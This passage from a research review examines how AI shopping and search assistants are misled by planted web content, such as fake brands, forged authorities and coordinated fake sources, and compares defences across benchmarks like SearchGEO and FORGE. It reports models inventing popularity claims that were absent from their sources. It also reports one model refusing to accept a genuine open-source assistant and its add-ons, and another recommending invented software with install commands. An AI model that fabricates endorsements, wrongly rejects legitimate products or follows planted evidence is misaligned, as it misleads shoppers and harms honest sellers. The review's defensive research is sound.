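Gemma often recommended the product even when it noticed the flaw. The product reached the top three 93% of the time when Gemma's answer missed the flaw, and 59% of the time when the answer still recognised it. Similarly, the agents that Robinson and colleagues tested often followed suggestions that they rated as bad. In *SafeGEO*, GPT-5.5 decided which products met the requirements, with a human check of 60 cases, so some of the supposed flaws may be labelling errors. Such errors could hardly explain the jump from 5% to 73%, because the same labels applied before and after.

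### Does reasoning help?

One might expect a model to catch more fakes if it thinks before answering. Luo and Chen tested this on two small models, running all 225 products with reasoning switched on and again with it off. Both did worse with reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.9% | 38.7% | 45.8% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 80.4% | 71.6% | 73.3% |

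Nothing else differed between the two runs, so reasoning appears to have made these models easier to mislead. The size of the effect is less certain. The main test seems to have used the same settings as the reasoning-on run, yet its fooled rates were 11 and 7 points lower, and the paper doesn't explain why. Compared with its main-test score, GLM improved by less than two points with reasoning off. Results from two small models are also limited evidence of how a large one would respond.

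Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, were typically about six times as long when the model mentioned the fake brand but didn't recommend it. The researchers sorted 1,350 answers from the six open models into three groups. The median trace was 1,312 characters long in the 340 answers where the fake didn't appear anywhere, 1,360 in the 703 that recommended it, and 7,983 in the 307 that mentioned it without recommending it.

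Luo and Chen conclude that a little reasoning leads a model to rely on the planted evidence, and that it stops doing so only after sustained scrutiny. That may be right, but the trace lengths are weak support for it. A longer trace is more likely to mention any given brand, so sorting answers by whether they mention the fake would tend to put long traces in the third group even if length did not protect the model. The models also differ in how much they write. Qwen3.5-9B averaged about five times as many reasoning tokens as GLM and had a much lower fooled rate, possibly for unrelated reasons. A better test would make the same model reason for longer on the same question.

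### Invented popularity

Models that recommended a fake brand often made up claims to support it. When asked to recommend screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Langyu second and said that technical communities often recommended it and that it had survived repeated drop tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked it first and wrote that review sites and user forums often named it as the top choice. According to Luo and Chen, the altered pages contained none of these claims.

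This is social proof, the appearance that many people use or approve of something, and the model itself supplied it. The researchers counted uses of 14 such stock phrases, which were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that named the fake as in answers that didn't. Hedging phrases were less common in answers that named the fake.

Some of this may be careless summary more than invention. Langyu did appear on three of the ten pages, in text that resembled forum and shopping-site entries, so a model could loosely call it popular with users. The drop tests are harder to explain as careless summary. The count also doesn't show that models embellish fake brands more than real ones. It compares one set of answers with another, and a model that gives an enthusiastic answer might exaggerate about every product on its list.

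Either way, the shopper may get a stronger endorsement than the seller planted. A shopper who doubts Langyu and opens the three altered pages would find a few favourable lines about a screen protector, but not the drop tests that made it sound like a safe choice.

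## Do assistants mistake coordinated sources for independent agreement?

A second source adds evidence only if it could have disagreed with the first. If two owners in different cities report that a purifier's fan rattles, their agreement is useful evidence because either could have found it silent. But a seller who writes a review, a news item and a forum post about a purifier will praise it in all three, however badly it works. For the same reason, the twelve comments in the earlier example were nearly worthless as evidence once one agency might have written them all.

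Checking several sources is still useful, and researchers are trying to train search agents to do it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for a model that grades an agent's answers. An answer passes if the sources cited for its main claim have at least two "evidence roots", such as two different experiments or two sets of interviews. Reposts, and articles based on the same press release, count as one root, so an agent that followed this rule would not treat a press release on ten websites as independent agreement. It would probably have more trouble with a seller who invents both a laboratory test and an owner's diary, because those look like two roots.

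### How SearchGEO works

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures how often invented sources lead to a recommendation. Its test framework, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The technology questions cover products such as password managers and antivirus software. Each question has a reference answer and a made-up product or service that the planted pages promote. For a question about supplements for type 2 diabetes, the made-up product is a pill called GlucoBalance Pro.

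Thirteen models worked as search agents and decided when to search again and when to answer. A program between the agent and the search engine returned up to ten saved Google results per search. It left the results unchanged in clean runs and replaced either the top result or the top three with invented pages in altered runs. The agent's first search always returned these pages in altered runs, so the experiment doesn't test whether a seller could get them to rank. Each model answered every question once with clean results and six times with altered ones, which gives 264 altered cases per model.

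The attack success rate is the share of altered cases in which the answer endorses the planted product. GPT-5.4-mini labeled each answer, and hedged endorsements counted, such as one that suggested GlucoBalance Pro but told the user to ask a doctor first. After the team corrected one of the labels, none of the 572 clean runs ended in an endorsement.

GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the first drafts of the invented pages and was one of the 13 models tested, so the team used Claude Opus 4.7 to check for bias. Claude agreed with the judge on every answer in a sample. When Claude rewrote a sample of the planted pages, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's results changed.

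### Hidden instructions and visible agreement

The altered runs used five methods, one of them in two versions.

| What the agent received | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
| Invented evidence, hidden in the same places | 2.4% |
| A snippet praising a product that the page itself never mentions | 1.2% |
| Forged authority: one page posing as an institution or expert | 14.2% |
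| Synthetic consensus: three pages of different types that agree without citing each other | 24.8% |
| Citation chain: a forged authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions almost always failed. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse commands in web pages, whereas planted evidence contains no command to refuse. Gemini 3 Flash's results fit this explanation. Text hidden in the same parts of a page succeeded 2.3% of the time when it contained a command and 18.2% of the time when it described an invented study.

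It is more surprising that citation chains succeed, because the pages openly depend on one another. A reader who followed the citations would find the same claim made three times. But the chain also includes a forged authority, so its lead over synthetic consensus doesn't show that models prefer dependent sources to independent ones.

| Model | All altered cases | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
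|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
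| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each figure for a single method comes from 44 questions, so one answer changes it by 2.3 points, but the differences between models are still far too large to be chance. Across all models, citation chains succeeded more often in consumer technology (65.7% of cases), the closest of the four subjects to shopping for a purifier, than in finance (18.2%).

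The models that endorsed the planted product least often seem to have avoided it in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results might be coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.36 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched most, at 4.90 times per question, but still endorsed the planted product in about a third of the citation-chain cases.

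### Does each extra source help?

Synthetic consensus uses three pages and forged authority only one, so the difference in their results could come from the number of pages alone. A test on Gemini 3 Flash checked this by varying the number of planted sources. Synthetic consensus succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating one institutional source two or three times added little.

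Gemini 3 Flash therefore wasn't misled by simple repetition, but it did treat a forum thread and a news article as confirming each other when one seller could have written both. The 39% also shows that a single source, with no other source to agree with it, had about half the effect of three.

The distinct sources differed in wording, website and type, so this test can't show which difference mattered. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, separated the effect of wording from that of the number of outlets. They showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that the models accepted.

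| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% | 100% |

The two small models counted reprints as confirmation, though Llama 3.2 did so only when the reprints carried different outlets' names. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. New wording is a poor sign of a new source because text is so easy to reword. When Metales and colleagues had three language models each rewrite 200 articles, a standard detector of copied text matched none of the rewrites to their originals.

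The models tested were older and were judging facts about people, so the percentages may not carry over to a current assistant comparing purifiers. The claims were also impossible to check, and the models accepted true ones about as often as false ones. It can be reasonable to believe a news report about a stranger, but it is a mistake to become much more confident because other outlets printed the same report.

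Much of this copying is innocent. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches they examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. An assistant that treated all matching text as evidence of a campaign would reject a lot of ordinary journalism.

### When the common source is known

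Models are much better at discounting agreement when the text says where the agreement comes from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, two speakers backed the same answer, relaying either the same record or separate ones. Switching from a shared record to separate records moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. But the result depends on the set-up. In another part of the same benchmark, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of their evidence, independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points.

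*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave newer models a cleaner problem with an exact answer. Two sources each made three reports about a hidden fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how closely one source's reports depended on each other. Three agreeing reports should count as three if they are fully independent and as one if they are copies. If they are partly dependent, each extra report adds something, but less than the one before. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth about 1.7 independent ones.

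Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies the weight of about 2.9 independent reports, so it hardly discounted them. GPT-6 Luna gave all the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting probability. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, while the other two used a little reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

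The best current models can therefore count independent sources when they have the relevant facts. A seller running a campaign hides the most important fact, that the same person wrote everything. Shao and colleagues gave their models no planted web pages, and SearchGEO included neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol, so it is unknown how often these two models would detect a common author without being told.

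A seller can also lie about where a claim comes from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even an unconfirmed statement of origin changes how much weight models give to evidence. Metales and colleagues found that such statements mainly lowered acceptance. A false note that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any of their four models, but a note calling them reprints of one wire story cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero.

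That is lower than the 64% Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a single report with no note, and it also rejected true claims when the note was present. It seems to have treated "one source" as a warning, when it should have counted the three reports as one. A company could exploit this by spreading a rumour that a competitor's genuine reviews all came from the same place.

### Shifts short of an endorsement

Planted sources can also change an answer without getting the product recommended. Chen and colleagues had the judge score, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from the reference answer towards the seller's aim. A neutral mention of the product scores 0.25, and presenting it as a possible option beside the standard advice scores 0.5. They counted an answer as a silent shift if it scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's clean answer but did not endorse the product.

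Citation chains caused silent shifts in 15.0% of the cases where they failed to win an endorsement, forged authority in 9.6% and synthetic consensus in 8.8%. The hidden and snippet methods hardly ever worked, so their rate of 2.5% to 2.7% probably shows roughly how often answers drift this far by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had about the same rate, with eight silent shifts in its 264 altered cases (3.0%).

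Finance had the fewest endorsements but 75 of the 183 silent shifts. For example, an answer might repeat an invented fund's estimate of future returns without recommending the fund. This would be very hard for a shopper to notice because the answer may contain no suspicious name to look up.

Models were also poor at judging their own altered answers. On the technology questions, they gave an average credibility score of 0.61 to their answers that endorsed a planted product. GPT-5.4-mini, which saw only the question and the answer, gave the same answers 0.30. For answers that didn't endorse the product, the two scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.75.

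### Why SearchGEO and FORGE disagree

SearchGEO and FORGE, the benchmark that swaps invented brands into genuine pages, give opposite results on which assistants best resist planted pages. Four models were tested in both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a planted product in SearchGEO but named the fake brand for about half the products in FORGE. Gemini 3 Flash had the worst result in SearchGEO and the best in FORGE's main test.

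| Model | SearchGEO, all altered cases | FORGE, brand swapped | FORGE, whole pages invented | FORGE, brand swapped, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% | 24% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 51.6% | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 40.4% | 99% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 13.3% | 56% | 60% |

No experiment has varied the differences between the two tests one at a time, so the explanations that follow are inferences. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most likely explanation is the difference in text. SearchGEO's pages were written to promote something, and the model's output often described them as promotional. FORGE's brand swaps add no promotional language to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better in the tests by Luo and Chen that used promotional text, and had the lowest fooled rate of all 12 models for wholly invented reviews.

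Promotional text doesn't explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the second-lowest rate with wholly invented reviews. Language probably explains more. FORGE's main test is in Chinese, while SearchGEO is in English. In the English version of FORGE, Gemini 3 Flash named the fake brand for 7 of 10 smartphone questions, compared with 1 of 15 in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat better in English than in the matching Chinese categories, so language can't explain its result. Luo and Chen didn't test wholly invented reviews in English, which would be the combination closest to SearchGEO.

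The two papers also ask different kinds of questions. FORGE asks for five recommendations, so a model with only three good candidates still has two places to fill, whereas many SearchGEO questions can be answered with general advice or an established product. This difference may exaggerate the conflict between their results, but it doesn't remove it. Even if only first place counts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose FORGE's fake brand 30% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash chose it 5% of the time.

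The difference in scoring seems to matter less. FORGE checks whether the fake name appears in the answer, while SearchGEO has a model judge whether the answer endorses the product. In practice the two measures are similar, because 99% of the fake brands FORGE counted were in the numbered list of recommendations.

The tests don't differ much in their supply of clean alternatives either. FORGE's models had seven unaltered pages out of ten, and so did SearchGEO's agents on their first search when three results were planted. But SearchGEO's agents could keep searching, and a query that differed enough from the original question went to the live web, where nothing was planted. DeepSeek V4 Pro made about 1.6 of these live searches per question, which may have helped it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only 0.12, too few to explain a perfect score.

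The benchmarks also differ on whether rank matters. In FORGE, a single altered page had almost no effect below first place. In SearchGEO, moving three agreeing pages to the middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Flash. Perhaps position matters less once several pages agree, but FORGE tested six other models, and SearchGEO's 44 questions are too few to detect a modest effect.

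The tests with promotional text are the closer match for astroturfing, since a shill post is written to sell. This favours Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a seller who learned of the model's weakness could copy honest owners' reviews of a competitor's purifier and change only the name.

### Rejecting a real product and accepting an invented one

A perfect score of 0.0% in SearchGEO doesn't prove that a model can tell planted products from genuine ones, because a model that refused to recommend anything would get the same score. Chen and colleagues looked at this in a smaller experiment with add-ons for AI agents. They wrote ten questions asking which add-on to install for OpenClaw, a real open-source personal assistant, to do jobs such as booking travel or running a payroll. A bad recommendation in this experiment is an instruction to install unknown software.

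With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied that OpenClaw or a way of extending it was legitimate in eight of the ten cases, and it gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. The team then planted three sources that agreed about an add-on that didn't exist. Claude refused all ten times, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented add-on every time and gave the command to install it.

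The team repeated the planted-source test with two other families of add-ons, asking six questions about each of the three families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the 18 invented add-ons, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed a planted product in only 0.8% of cases. Its knowledge of established password managers may have protected it in that test, and its knowledge of add-ons for new software was presumably much more limited. Even hidden text, which had almost never worked in the main test, got GPT-5.4-mini to recommend an OpenClaw add-on in all four attempts.

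Claude's refusals were less severe when the add-on could only read information. In four such cases, including one where the add-on summarized flight prices instead of booking automatically, Claude no longer denied that OpenClaw was real, but it gave a useful answer in only one of the four. In 11 cases from clean tests of another agent's add-ons and ordinary developer tools, it never rejected a genuine product. Chen and colleagues didn't separate the effect of an unfamiliar name from the effect of having few good pages to read.

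These two errors harm different people. An assistant that makes GPT-5.4-mini's error recommends a purifier that three planted pages praise. An assistant that makes Claude's error tells the shopper to avoid a good purifier from a company that opened last year, and an honest newcomer loses the sale. A seller could benefit from the second error by filling a product category with so many fake pages that a cautious assistant recommends only established brands. SearchGEO's main results can't show how common false rejections are, because the team counted them only in the add-on tests.

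## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

A good defence keeps fake endorsements out of the answer and leaves in what genuine owners know. An assistant that never recommended anything would be safe from shill posts, but it would be useless to shoppers. Researchers have measured how well defences block fake endorsements far better than how much genuine testimony they remove, because it is easier to count how often an invented brand appears in an answer than to notice that a warning about a rattling fan is missing.

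### Blocking or demoting forums

The bluntest defence is to block sites that host user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, in Co-STORM, one of the open research agents they had attacked. This rules out every attack that depends on those sites. Across 176 questions, the average number of pages the agent retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because it didn't search for replacements. A grading model's average score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a scale from 1 to 5.

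The small change in score is weak evidence that removing UGC does little harm, because the score rated coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and Zhang and colleagues say it mainly reflects how well the underlying model (GPT-4o-mini) puts a report together. A report that leaves out every owner's complaint can still be relevant and well organised. Nobody checked whether the recommendations got worse. Removing UGC may also do more harm to OmniThink, which retrieves only about six pages per question and gets nearly a quarter of them from UGC.

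Luo and Chen tried a gentler version in FORGE, keeping all ten pages but putting editorial sites first, shops and listings second, and user-generated content last. Across six open models, the reordering lowered the pooled fooled rate from 50.4% to 42.1%. It stopped about a third of the fake recommendations but also caused new ones, so the net relative reduction was only 17%.

The new ones probably come from the design of the test. FORGE altered the top three search results whatever kind of site they were on, so the reordering sometimes moved an altered editorial page into first place. Someone planting comments on Reddit usually can't edit a newspaper, so the method might do better against shill posts than the 17% measured in this test. But the researchers sorted only 63 domains by hand and treated every other site as commercial, so a fake review site set up last week would rank above a Reddit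 thread.

Reordering keeps every page, but it can still reduce the influence of honest ones. In FORGE, an altered page had very little effect when it ranked below first place. If the same is true of honest pages, moving a thread by genuine owners from first to eighth is nearly as bad as deleting it.

### Demoting pages written for AI

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, report a much better tradeoff. Their system, GEO Defender, targets pages rewritten to appeal to AI systems. It trains a small ranking model on sets of three pages: an original, its rewritten version, and another honest page on the same question. The model learns to rank the rewritten page below both honest pages while keeping those two in their usual order.

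Some rewritten pages still get through, so the assistant also receives a written list of advice on which sources to rely on. Another model builds this list by comparing answers where the defence worked with answers where it failed. An answer also counts as a failure if the assistant ignored too many honest pages, a sensible precaution that most of the other defences lack.

GEO Defender cut the average success rate of seven kinds of rewriting from 50.32% to 6.20% on two closed models and three open ones. The assistants used honest evidence 94.12% as often as they had before. The system needed only 36 training cases and also worked on kinds of rewriting that weren't among those cases.

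But these rewrites kept the facts of the original page and changed only the presentation. A shill comment about a purifier has no honest original to compare it with, and its main fault is that the author never owned the machine. The results therefore provide little evidence about invented praise. Li and colleagues also point out that rewriters add statistics and citations, which good pages have as well. A company that adds real test data to its product page could look like a manipulator.

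*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* raises a similar concern about who is harmed by a filter's mistakes. A strict filter against promotion may penalise small publishers that are legitimately describing their own products, while a lax one favours whoever can publish the most. The survey recommends judging a defence by the attacks it stops, its false positives and its effects on competition. For example, wrongly filtering out the website of a new purifier company with twelve customers could remove most of the evidence that its product exists.

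### Screening for suspicious text

Some older attacks on retrieval systems used computer-optimised strings of words that read like gibberish. A filter can catch those by measuring perplexity, which is roughly how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works on planted recommendations, using 300 genuine snippets and 300 with promotional text added.

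The planted snippets were more fluent than the genuine ones. With GPT-2 as the measuring model, a random planted snippet was less surprising than a random genuine one about 67% of the time. Two other methods gave 62% and 65%. A filter that discarded odd-sounding text would therefore remove more genuine comments than planted ones. A filter that discarded polished text would do only modestly better than chance, and it would penalise owners who write carefully.

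A language model could instead read each snippet and judge whether someone planted it. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls this would take, but not how accurate it would be. Screening only user-generated content would add 7–11% to the number of calls their three agents make, which seems acceptable, while screening every page would add 33–61%. Accuracy is the bigger worry, since more than half of the posts that GPT-4o flagged as covert advertisements in the CHASM tests were ordinary posts.

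### Why one warning backfired and another helped

A developer can also tell the model to be careful. Luo and Chen instructed models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands that lacked enough support from multiple independent sources, and to give such brands less weight or leave them out. With this instruction, the fooled rate rose by 10.5 percentage points across the 12 models.

| Model | Fake named, no warning | Fake named, with warning |
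|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 53% |
| Six open models, average | 52% | 49% |

The six closed models got worse by an average of 24 points. The decline was largest for phones and computers (32 points across all 12 models), where models had resisted fakes best without the warning, and was 5 points for home appliances.

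Luo and Chen think the warning draws a model's attention to a strange name it would otherwise have passed over. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation may be that the warning tells the model to look for support from several sources, and the fake brand appeared on three pages with different addresses. About half of the genuine brands that the models recommended appeared on fewer than three of the ten pages. A model that followed the instruction literally could drop those brands and keep the fake. Repeating the test with only one altered page would help settle this.

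Chen and colleagues got the opposite result in SearchGEO with a longer instruction. The instruction ranks types of evidence in five tiers and tells the model to check that a site is authentic, require two or three independent sources for a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. The attack success rate fell in all three models tested.

| Model | All altered cases | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
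|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% → 24.6% | 27.3% → 25.0% | 72.7% → 54.5% | 65.9% → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% → 12.9% | 22.7% → 18.2% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 61.4% → 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% → 6.1% | 25.0% → 4.5% | 29.5% → 6.8% | 45.5% → 25.0% |

With the instruction, evidence hidden in a page's code stopped working on Gemini entirely, which accounted for nearly half of its improvement. The instruction made no real difference to citation chains, which still worked on Gemini about two thirds of the time.

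In tests of Gemini 3 Flash, which was in both experiments, a warning made it 31 points worse in FORGE and 7 points better in SearchGEO, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. SearchGEO's warning directs attention to source quality, while FORGE's directs it to brand familiarity. The planted text probably matters too, because a model that checks sources can find something wrong with SearchGEO's invented pages but much less with FORGE's real reviews.

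SearchGEO also doesn't require a model to name five products, so the model can more easily avoid recommending one that looks suspicious. Neither team tried its instruction on the other's test, so nobody knows which of these differences matters most.

We also don't know whether either warning made answers less useful. Chen and colleagues checked that no answer endorsed the invented product when the search results were clean, but they didn't check whether the answers were still useful. In Robinson and colleagues' tests of agents with an adviser, their warning lowered scores by 15.6 points when the advice was honest.

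The software around a model can matter as much as the instruction. When Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside the personal assistant OpenClaw, with nearly default settings, the attack success rate fell for DeepSeek and MiniMax. Gemini's rate rose slightly overall, and from 27.3% to 59.1% on forged authority attacks. So a developer who switches models can't assume the old safeguards still work.

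### Checking claims before ranking

Asking the model for a specific check seems to work better than asking it to be careful. Wen and colleagues compared five defences in *SafeGEO*, where one misleading source promotes a real product that is a poor fit for the shopper. A general instruction to require clear support for important claims cut the product's appearances in the top three by up to 15.1 percentage points. Having the model list the evidence for and against each product's main claims before ranking them cut these appearances by up to 39.2 points.

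Suppose a seller claims that a purifier is silent at night, but a specification sheet lists 48 decibels on the lowest setting. A model that reads both and then writes a recommendation may repeat the more enthusiastic claim. It is more likely to detect the conflict if it has to compare the two side by side.

Neither measure brought the results back to where they were without the attack, even though every other source in *SafeGEO* was truthful and contradicting evidence was therefore often available. In a forum thread where nobody has measured a product's noise, there may be no evidence to contradict a false claim that it is silent.

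### Filtering the finished answer

Luo and Chen also tested two filters that remove brands after the model has written its answer. One keeps a brand only if the same model had named it when asked for five recommendations without any web pages. Across six open models, it removed 95% of the fakes but also 68% of the genuine recommendations. The filter is very strict, because it would reject a well-known brand that the model would have named sixth, and any company founded after the model was trained.

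The other filter keeps a brand only if enough of the ten pages mention it. The results below are averages over all 12 models.

| Pages that must mention the brand | Fakes removed | Genuine recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

The jump from 2% to 90% results from the experiment's design. The researchers planted the fake on exactly three pages, so a threshold of four pages was bound to catch it. A seller who knew about the filter would plant a fourth page. Honest brands can't respond so easily, and many good products appear on only one or two pages because most pages in these searches focus on different brands.

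At a threshold of four, an answer with one fake and four genuine products would typically shrink to one or two. Luo and Chen count any real brand as a genuine recommendation, whatever its quality, so their figures measure lost choice more than lost quality. Losing two thirds of the list would still make the assistant much less useful for comparing products.

Zhang and colleagues tried to detect manipulation by looking for reports that seemed out of place. They compared each manipulated report with the one the same agent wrote for the same question without the attack. The two were more alike than two clean reports on related questions. This isn't surprising, because adding one product to a long report changes only a sentence or two. A real assistant also wouldn't have the clean version to compare with.

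### Counting each claim once

In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) try to stop a large number of reviews from carrying more weight than the information in them justifies, rather than trying to identify the fake ones.

The dataset contains 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from JD and Taobao, two Chinese shopping sites, in 20 categories such as air conditioners and robot vacuums. Only about 20% of the sampled review text was about a specific product feature. The rest was mostly general praise and emotion.

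General praise, with no facts in it, was enough to change a product's ranking. The researchers took the product that a model had ranked last and added one sentence of such praise to some of its reviews. The more reviews they altered, the higher both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-122B ranked the product.

ANTIDOTE's defence against this has two steps. A language model first reduces each review to claims about particular features and discards everything else. "Life-changing, buy it now" disappears, while "I can't hear it at night" becomes a positive claim about noise. The model then groups claims that mean the same thing and records only whether each one is present:

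x = 1 if at least one review makes the claim, and 0 if none does

Forty reviews calling a purifier quiet at night therefore count the same as one. A complaint about noise has its own entry, so repeated praise can't outweigh it.

With the full system, adding general praise to every review moved the last-ranked product up only two places. Without the second step, the product rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. The first step apparently lets some empty praise through, and the second limits its effect by counting it only once.

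The researchers also added false claims about specific features, which are closer to what a skilled shill would write. The table shows how many places the last-ranked product gained in lists averaging 52 products.

| Model and defence | 20% of reviews altered | 60% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no defence | 13 | 28 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5, warning | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5, each claim counted once | 10 | 13 | 14 |
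| Qwen3.5-122B, no defence | 18 | 33 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, warning | 16 | 24 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, each claim counted once | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Counting repeated claims only once makes a large campaign hardly more effective than a small one, but it does much less to weaken a small one. With a fifth of the reviews altered, the product still rose 10 places with GPT-5.5, compared with 13 without a defence. Hou and colleagues say the method doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a false claim has its full effect the first time it appears and only its repetitions are discounted.

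The same rule discards useful evidence from honest reviews. If thirty owners who don't know one another report the same cracked hinge, that is much stronger evidence than one report, but ANTIDOTE records both the same way. It could also give a rival's single invented complaint as much weight as a fault that hundreds of owners have reported. A compromise would be to let each repeat of a claim add a little weight, as partly dependent reports should, but that requires some estimate of how independent the reviewers are.

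Hou and colleagues found no sign of this loss in their own quality measure. With GPT-5.5 on Taobao, counting each claim only once raised the share of recommended products that suited the shopper from 56.0% to 57.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged suitability from product data and the original reviews, so the measure doesn't show whether the products lasted. The step also increased the text the models processed from about 87,000 tokens to 150,000, though a shop could prepare the summaries in advance.

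### Using information about authors

None of these defences uses information about who wrote a comment. ANTIDOTE uses no data about reviewers, and FORGE's reordering depends only on the type of site. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking where claims come from and checking whether sources are independent, because planted evidence works by misrepresenting both. They didn't build or test such a system.

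Platforms are in a better position than assistants to detect coordinated recommendations. Amazon could look for groups of products that share the same reviewers, a signal that He and colleagues found relatively hard to evade. A forum could attach a warning to a thread, such as "several of these accounts recommend the same brands", without naming anyone. The warning would sometimes be wrong, and the people it discredited might never find out because they wouldn't see the assistant's answer. Campaigns that paid real product owners would often escape the warning.

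### Comparing two purifiers from one thread

Until assistants get that kind of information, they can at least keep different kinds of evidence separate. In an invented example, a shopper wants a quiet purifier for a 12-square-metre bedroom and asks whether to buy A or B. The assistant finds a forum thread, the two manufacturers' pages and one laboratory test.

| Evidence | Purifier A | Purifier B |
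|---|---|---|
| Independent test | None found | Cleans 190 m³ of air an hour at full speed; 27 decibels on lowest setting |
| Manufacturer's claim | 240 m³ an hour; "whisper quiet" | 200 m³ an hour |
| Price and filters | $150; a $30 filter every six months | $190; a $45 filter every year |
| Specific reports in the thread | One owner says the display light stays on all night | Two say the fan began to rattle after a year; one of them got a free replacement |
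| General praise in the thread | Nine comments, such as "life-changing" | One comment |

An assistant that went by the number of favourable comments would choose A. One that blocked forums would choose B but wouldn't mention the rattle. A better answer might read like this:

> I'd choose B by a small margin. In an independent test, it cleaned 190 cubic metres of air an hour at full speed, enough to filter the air in your bedroom about six times, and it was quiet on its lowest setting. I couldn't find an independent test of A, only the manufacturer's figures. B costs more to buy, but with filters it comes to about $280 over three years, compared with $300 for A. Two people in the thread say B's fan started rattling after a year, and one of them got a free replacement. Someone else says A's display light stays on all night. Nine other comments praise A without specifics, so I gave them very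 little weight. I can't tell who wrote any of these comments or whether anyone was paid. I'd switch to A if an independent test showed it was as quiet as B and you didn't mind the light. I'd also reconsider if many more owners reported the rattle, especially after the warranty had run out.

The shopper can see which parts of the answer depend on trusting strangers. The assistant doesn't accuse the nine people who praised A of being shills, and it doesn't need to, because the choice would be the same if they all were.

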